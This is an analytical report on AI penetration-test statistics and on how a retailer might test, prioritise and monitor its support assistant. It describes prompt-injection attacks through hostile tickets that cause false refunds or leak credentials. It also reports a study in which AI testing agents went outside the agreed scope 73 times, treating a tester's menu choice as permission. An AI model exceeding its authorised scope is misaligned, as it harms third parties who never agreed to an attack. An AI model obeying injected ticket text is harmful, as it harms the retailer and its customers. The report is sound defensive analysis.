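A severe flaw in Active Directory usually matters more than one in an AI assistant. An intruder who controls Active Directory can take over almost any account in the company, while one who deceives the assistant gets only the access that the assistant's accounts have.

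### The flaws behind the numbers

*The AI Pentesting Pulse* (Cobalt, 2026) gives the frequency and severity of several types of flaw in Cobalt's AI tests. Prompt injection is the most common, but it doesn't explain why so many AI findings are high risk.

| Flaw | Share of AI findings | Share of these rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Improper output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
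| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Excessive agency | 4.0% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugins and model theft | 0.5% | 50.0% |

Excluding prompt injections, about 31% of AI findings are high risk, almost the same as the overall 32%. This may be because testers grade all AI findings more harshly, or because AI tests produce fewer minor findings, as in the example of the assistant and the web shop.

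The mix of conventional and new flaws that Cobalt describes in AI applications cannot by itself explain why 32% of the flaws are high risk. If the conventional flaws were high risk at the usual rate of 12%, they would lower that share.

The percentages in the table fit a total of about 400 AI findings, or a multiple of that. If the total was 400, the last row is based on two findings, one of them severe. Cobalt calls such flaws "catastrophic when they land", but two findings are far too few to support a severity rate.

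CyberCX's testers often found a weakness that was partly an AI problem and partly an ordinary programming mistake. According to the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* summary, some applications stored the user's identity and permissions in the text the model reads, where the right prompt could overwrite them. For example, the retailer's assistant might be told that it is serving customer 4417 and may open only that customer's orders, and an attacker could write a message that changes the number. The retailer could fix this by having the order service check who is logged in, without improving the model.

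BreachLock found at least one weakness from OWASP's language model list in every AI application it tested. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the list is broad, and BreachLock even counted missing web security headers under the list's misinformation entry. Security tests also normally find something. Every Cobalt test in the Cyentia Institute's 2025 sample, whatever the target, produced at least one reportable issue.

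BreachLock's report is also inconsistent. It says in one place that prompt injection made up 28% of AI findings, and in another that it affected 28% of AI applications. *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeats the second version. The first is more likely to be correct, because the ten categories in BreachLock's chart add up to 100%. The report's charts for five industries rate 7% to 11% of findings as critical, but the overall rate it gives is 0.17%. These problems make the report the least reliable of the three sources. BreachLock's founder also says of the AI results that "the sample is early".

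### Who orders the tests and who grades the findings

Customers decide what testers examine, so none of these samples represents AI systems in general. A company may order an AI test because its engineers already distrust the system. Shadow AI Watch points out that CyberCX's data covers only organisations that pay for testing, and expects others to do worse. That is plausible, but organisations that don't pay for testing probably have weaker servers and web applications too.

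Many web applications have been tested and repaired for years, while many AI systems are being tested for the first time. CyberCX thinks companies are deploying AI without the governance and controls they apply to other technology. If so, repeated testing should close some of the gap, even without progress against prompt injection.

Cobalt argues that inexperience cannot be the explanation, because the ratio between AI and other findings has held for two years. But the ratio could also hold because new customers keep arriving with untested AI systems. The 2026 analysis also covers five years of tests and probably shares many of them with the 2025 edition, so the similar result is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

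The firms set their own severity grades, and their methods change. CyberCX reprocessed its older data for the 2026 report, so some figures do not match the previous edition. BreachLock sorted its AI findings by OWASP's 2025 list, not the current one. Grades for AI flaws are probably the least settled, since two competent testers could easily disagree about how serious a leaked system prompt is.

Results also depend on how testers work. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course page on testing AI systems, describes testers who supervise an AI agent as it searches a system's source code. They commonly find five critical flaws on the first day, in systems that a skilled person tested a year earlier. SANS sells the training, so it may have picked striking cases. But if these results are typical, older tests missed many serious flaws in conventional software, and those missed flaws may explain some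 of the gap between web and AI applications.

All three firms sell AI tests and benefit from alarming results. Cobalt gave its data to the Cyentia Institute for independent analysis, which guards against calculation errors but not against harsh grading by Cobalt's testers. CyberCX has less reason to exaggerate the difference between AI systems and internal networks, because it sells tests of both.

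### Why so many serious AI flaws stay open

Companies had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws that Cobalt found in its tests of AI systems, compared with 77.3% for programming interfaces. The AI rate was the lowest for any type of test. A year earlier it was only 21%, while companies fixed 68% of cloud flaws, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025).

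Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws in the models, which customers often cannot fix, in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. This explanation fits prompt injection in the retailer's rented model, but not improper output handling or excessive agency, which together make up about 14% of Cobalt's AI findings. The retailer could fix both by changing its own code and permissions. The rise in the repair rate from 21% to 38% in a year also suggests that customers could have fixed many of the unrepaired flaws.

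The repair rate may also make AI systems look more exposed than they are. If the retailer caps its refunds, a hostile ticket may do little harm, but a tester might leave the finding open because the injection still works. AI findings are also probably newer on average, so companies have had less time to fix them.

The median time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 to 36 days. Cobalt considers this a good sign, arguing that companies used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones. That is plausible, since a flaw doesn't affect the median until someone fixes it. But the median would also rise if companies had become slower at fixing flaws, and the figures don't rule that out.

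Some comparisons exaggerate the repair problem. Cobalt says that two out of three high-risk AI flaws go unresolved, but its own figure is 62%, closer to three in five. That leaves 38% resolved, while the Cyentia Institute reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. Comparing these rates overstates the gap, because the 38% appears to pool findings from all companies rather than describe a typical one.

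Repair rates from different firms are not comparable either. BreachLock reports that customers resolved 4.3% of all findings and 5.3% of critical ones, while Cobalt reports 52% for all findings. Differences in customers' diligence are unlikely to explain the whole twelvefold gap. The firms probably measure repairs differently, and BreachLock's total includes a huge number of certificate problems that customers may never bother to fix.

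### AI systems in real breaches

Tests show what an attacker could do, and breach data records actual attacks that victims noticed. IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The share among all organisations is probably much lower, because the sample included only those that had been breached.

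A year earlier, IBM (2025) had put the figure at 13%, with another 8% of organisations unsure. The increase may mean that attackers are more interested in AI systems, or only that companies use more of them.

The causes of AI breaches matter more for deciding what to test. In the 2026 study, the most common were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems, at 27% each. This is some of the best evidence that attackers often reach AI through the software around it. But if the percentages refer to organisations that had AI breaches, each represents only about 30 companies. Victims may also have missed some prompt injections.

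IBM's 2025 study found that 97% of organisations with AI breaches lacked access controls for AI. This does not prove that missing controls caused the breaches, because nearly all the other organisations may have lacked them too.

According to the headline of IBM's 2026 release, one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled". This figure counts breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, whatever system they attacked, so it does not measure the weakness of AI systems.

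Some AI incidents do not involve an attack. In the survey accompanying Cobalt's test data, 19% of organisations reported an AI security incident, but Cobalt attributes 44% of those incidents to staff using AI tools without approval. The *CyberCX 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which summarises that firm's work on real incidents, says that 2025 was the first year clients called the firm in because staff had pasted confidential data into public AI tools. A penetration test of the retailer's assistant would not stop an employee from doing this.

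Most intruders still use older methods. The security company Sophos examined 661 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and BusinessDay's *Identity flaws drive 67% of cyber incidents, Sophos finds* reports that two-thirds of them began with identity flaws. Intruders got in by guessing passwords by brute force almost as often as by exploiting software flaws. They took a median of 3.4 hours to reach an Active Directory server, the type of target with the highest rate of severe findings in the CyberCX table.

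A high rate of severe findings does not by itself mean that attacks will follow. CyberCX's finance and insurance customers had the lowest rate of any industry, 22%, but their industry accounted for almost one in five of the incidents CyberCX handled in 2025, more than any other (CyberCX, 2026). CyberCX attributes this to criminals going where the money is. By the same reasoning, a badly secured chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours may interest criminals less than a better-protected assistant that can issue refunds.

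## What the findings mean for defending an AI deployment

An organisation may have only a few days of testers' time to cover both the new weakness in AI systems and the older ones that intruders mostly use. It has to decide how often to test, where to start and which findings to fix first.

### Faster attackers

Testing firms often argue that an annual test is out of date because attackers have become faster and companies change their software every week. The evidence that attackers have become faster is fairly strong. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) described a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explains that criminals are using software built for red teaming, together with cheap open models. The agents search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little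 to run. The NCSC says the weaknesses they exploit are all familiar, but attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface in minutes.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, gives an example from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, with very little further instruction. The agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90 minutes.

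Attackers also move quickly once a flaw becomes public. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI providers, within 36 hours of its disclosure. They targeted databases that held the providers' keys. In June, CISA ordered US federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws within three days.

The size of the increase is less certain. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a Reuters survey of 16 security companies that had seen breaches rise by 30% to 100%. The sample is small, and the companies sell help to victims. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. The evidence of a surge therefore covers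 only about three months.

A test from December suggests that attackers will become more capable still. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful attack as $168. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the network had no defenders or cloud systems, so a real company would be harder to attack. Even so, the NCSC thinks a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

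Faster attackers are a stronger reason to patch faster than to run more penetration tests. If a flaw appears at a random time between annual tests, testers won't have a chance to find it for six months on average. Monthly tests would cut the delay to about two weeks, which is still too slow against an attacker who needs 36 hours. The NCSC therefore asks organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, and to patch the rest within hours.

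### Weekly releases

Most of the evidence that software changes too quickly for annual tests comes from companies that sell an alternative. Aikido Security's *State of AI in Pentesting* surveyed 400 security and engineering leaders at cloud-native companies in the United States and four European countries. It found that 76% deploy significant changes weekly or faster, but only 21% validate security on every release. Nearly half said findings are often or always outdated when they arrive.

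An average test took 2.6 weeks and cost about €25,000. A company that releases weekly would ship two or three versions before a test ended, and testing each one separately would cost about €1.3 million a year.

Similarly, 53% of the 400 North American security professionals in Omdia's survey said that traditional testing gives a static view that is obsolete by the time the report arrives, according to Cobalt's *Majority of Security Leaders Say Traditional Pentesting Can’t Keep Pace*. Cobalt paid for the survey and sells "pentesting as a service", which gives customers more continuous testing. Neither survey measured whether companies with outdated reports suffered more break-ins. A report that is wrong about last week's code can still correctly identify older problems, such as an excessive permission that has survived fifty releases.

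Another answer in Aikido Security's survey weakens the case for testing every release. Asked how often they would validate security in an ideal world, only 26% of leaders chose every release, while 43%, the largest group, chose at least quarterly. The share who already test every release is 21%, only five points lower, so the gap between practice and preference is much smaller than the contrast between 76% and 21% implies.

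Both surveys asked about software in general. Testing on a fixed schedule suits an AI system even less than it suits other software, because the system's rented model and its documents can change between releases.

### Events that should trigger a retest

The retailer should repeat part of its test whenever someone changes what the assistant reads, what it can do or which model it uses.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
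|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attacks that used to fail may work | All saved attacks, plus some new ones |
| New tool | A deceived assistant can do something it could not do before | Forged requests to the tool, and hostile tickets that try to trigger it |
| New data source | Outsiders may be able to plant text in it, or customers may see passages they have no right to read | A planted document, and searches from several customers' accounts |
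| New permission | An old injection can do more damage | Direct checks of what the account can now reach |
| New standing instruction | The new wording may weaken an old rule | Saved attacks on that rule, plus ordinary requests |

Most of these retests can be small. If the retailer adds a tool that changes delivery addresses, a tester can spend a day on that tool without retesting the servers. Adding a sentence about Christmas opening hours probably only requires rerunning the saved attacks automatically.

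The retailer also has to decide what result should stop a release. Suppose a saved attack worked 2% of the time on the old model. If the new model is equally resistant, 300 tries should produce about six successes. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many would be good reason to delay the release.

These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. If the provider offers fixed model versions, the retailer can stay on one until it has tested the next. If the provider updates a model without notice, the retailer should run its saved attacks on a schedule, perhaps every week. The retailer also needs a full test at least once a year, because staff will forget to report some changes, and changes that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

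### Whether AI agents can do the extra testing

Agentic penetration testing could make frequent tests affordable, and independent studies suggest that it works well on ordinary networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which divides the job among smaller agents and checks their findings before submitting them.

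The better of two versions of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded both severity and technical difficulty. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, compared with six of the other version's 11. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. These agents used models from 2025, and agents using current models would probably do better.

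In a more recent experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Automation*) paired 40 testers by experience and gave each eight hours to attack an identical test network. One member of each pair could use a coding agent, and the other could use no language model.

| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 15.3 on average | 5.6 on average | 22 |
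| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the agreed scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

A buyer who counted findings would have chosen the agent working alone, even though it never got past the outer network. It kept exploring an application that gave it no way further in. When one human tester's AI stalled on the same application, the tester told it to try another, which led into the internal network. A tester without AI had the highest individual score, and 16 findings, one of them critical, came only from testers without AI.

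The scope problem is serious for AI deployments because the systems next to the retailer's assistant belong to its model provider and other suppliers, who have not agreed to an attack. In one session, the AI suggested testing a forbidden network, the tester picked that option from a list, and the AI then treated the choice as permission. Written instructions and human supervision both failed, so Yu and colleagues recommend network controls that block forbidden targets. The retailer should set up these controls before it starts a testing agent.

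More findings also mean more checking. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings from AI-assisted testers, compared with about a fifth of those from testers without AI. Because the AI-assisted testers submitted three times as many findings, the experts rejected about 105 of theirs, compared with 27 from the other group.

Neither study covers AI systems as targets in much detail. Lin and colleagues describe a network of mostly Unix machines and connected devices, and Yu and colleagues describe web applications, gateways and internal machines. The results show that an agent can cheaply search the servers and web applications around the retailer's assistant, and that a criminal's agent could do the same. Whether an agent would try to hide an instruction in an old ticket remains untested in these studies. The red teaming agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built does attack AI models,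 and if it saves as much preparation time as they say, frequent retests of a model should become much cheaper.

### What to test first

The companies in Synack's survey tested an average of 32% of their attack surface a year, so most buyers have to leave something out. It makes sense to start with any AI system that reads outsiders' text and can also move money or disclose private data, such as the retailer's support assistant. A tool that summarises news articles for the marketing team can wait, because although it reads plenty of outside text, an attacker would gain little by deceiving it.

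When testing the assistant, testers should begin with the checks that give a definite answer. In a day or two, they can find out which pages and services respond without a login, what each account can do, and whether the refund service enforces its limits. They should then take over the assistant's accounts, as if an injection had already worked, and see how much they can steal.

A security team can decide which prompt injections are worth measuring once it knows what a deceived assistant could do. If a retailer's assistant could only quote the returns policy, sending it 300 hostile tickets to learn whether the injections succeed 1% or 2% of the time would be pointless. The retailer would want a precise figure, or a different design, if the assistant could email the customer list to a stranger.

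The contract should still reserve some days for injections, so that the earlier checks do not use up all the time.

### Four findings that compete for repair

Suppose a test of the retailer's assistant produces four findings. All the figures in this example are invented.

- A hostile ticket triggers a false refund in 2% of attempts.
- The assistant's cloud role can run commands on the machine that holds the order database.
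- An administration page for the assistant is open to the internet and asks for no password.
- An internet-facing server that stores customers' photographs lacks an update, and someone has published a working exploit for the flaw.

The testers might well grade all four as high, which would not help the retailer decide where to begin.

The injection is the easiest to price. Suppose attackers send 500 hostile tickets a month and ask for £200 each time, which only the system prompt forbids. The expected loss is:

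500 × 2% × £200 = £2,000 a month

The retailer could change the refund service so that an employee must approve any refund above £20. If attackers then switched to £20 claims, the loss would be:

500 × 2% × £20 = £200 a month

The cap saves the retailer money without making the model any harder to deceive. To get the same saving from a better model, the retailer would need one that only 0.2% of attacks would deceive. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 failed attacks in a row, while checking the cap takes a single request.

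Some attackers might keep asking for £200 and hope that a tired employee says yes. If employees wrongly approved one request in ten, those mistakes would also cost £200 a month.

The cap also adds approval costs. If 1,000 honest customers a month are owed more than £20, and each approval takes two minutes of an employee's time at £15 an hour, the approvals cost £500 a month and the retailer still comes out £1,300 ahead. With 3,600 such customers, it would only break even, and a higher cap would probably make more sense.

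The other three findings are harder to put a monetary cost on, so the retailer has to judge them by what an attacker could reach and how easily.

| Order | Finding | Reach | Ease of attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administration page | The assistant's instructions, settings and stored keys | Anyone who finds the address can use it | Take it off the internet, require a login and replace the keys |
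| 2 | Unpatched server | The server and customers' photographs | Published exploit; no account needed | Install the update |
| 3 | Cloud role | Every order in the database | The attacker first needs the role's credentials | Remove the permission |
| 4 | Refund injection | £2,000 a month, or £200 with the cap | Anyone can send a ticket, but 98% of attempts fail | Cap refunds in the refund service |

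The administration page comes first because it has wide reach and takes almost no effort to exploit. An attacker's agent that searches every internet-facing address will probably find the page soon, and could then rewrite the assistant's instructions without prompt injection.

Second and third place are harder to separate. The cloud role gives access to more valuable data than the photograph server does, but an attacker cannot use it directly. The role would move up to second if a hostile ticket could make the assistant reveal the role's credentials, as in the attack with the cracked kettle. If such a ticket also worked 2% of the time, an attacker who sent 50 of them would have a 64% chance of success. The role would also move up if the unpatched server used it, because the published exploit would then give an attacker access to every order. Removing the permission takes minutes once the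 retailer has checked that no maintenance job depends on it, so there is little reason to wait until next week.

The injection comes last even though it is the only finding with a known cost. If the theft of the order database would cost the retailer £500,000, a 0.4% chance of theft each month would be as bad as losing £2,000 a month to false refunds. An open administration page probably makes the chance of theft higher than 0.4%.

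The ranking applies only to an injection that causes refunds. If the same 2% attack made the assistant send out the customer list, one success would leak the whole list, so the attack would rank at the top with the administration page. The loss from refunds also depends on volume. If someone posted the hostile ticket on a forum and attackers sent 5,000 copies a month, the loss without a cap would be £20,000.

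### Checking the repairs and watching for attacks

In Aikido Security's survey, only 40% of companies retested promptly after a fix, while 42% delayed because of cost or scheduling. The retailer can avoid most of that delay because its own staff can check three of these four repairs in a few minutes.

- **Administration page:** Request the page from outside the company without a login, and confirm that the old keys no longer work. Look for similar pages too, since whoever left one open may have left others.
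- **Unpatched server:** Confirm the new version and repeat the testers' exploit. Search the server for signs of an earlier intruder, because an update does not remove one.
- **Cloud role:** Use the role's credentials to send a command to the database machine and check that the cloud service refuses it.
- **Refund injection:** Ask the refund service for £21, then for several £20 refunds on one order, which a simple cap would allow. Send the hostile tickets again after every change in the table of triggers.

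Monitoring covers the weeks between tests. The NCSC says current AI attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, though Martin reports its warning that future versions may be stealthier. The retailer's figures also support monitoring, because 490 of 500 hostile tickets fail and those failures are the best warning it will get. It should log each ticket with the tool requests that followed, and raise an alarm when many similar tickets arrive or the refund service rejects more requests than usual. For the other findings, it should watch for logins to the administration page from unfamiliar addresses, new programs on the photograph server and any command that the assistant's cloud role tries to send.

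The retailer also has to respond in time. The NCSC has warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. An employee who reads the logs on Monday cannot stop what the assistant did on Saturday night, so the refund service needs an automatic limit. If it normally issues 40 refunds a day without approval, the retailer could have it pause at 100, which limits a day's loss to £2,000. The rush of returns after Christmas would probably trigger the pause by accident, so the threshold has to change with the season.

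Darktrace, which sells security monitoring, says the NCSC's recommendations include separate identities for agents and the ability to intervene. If the assistant has its own account, the retailer can see which refunds the assistant issued and switch off only that account. Employees could then keep paying refunds by hand while someone reads the tickets.
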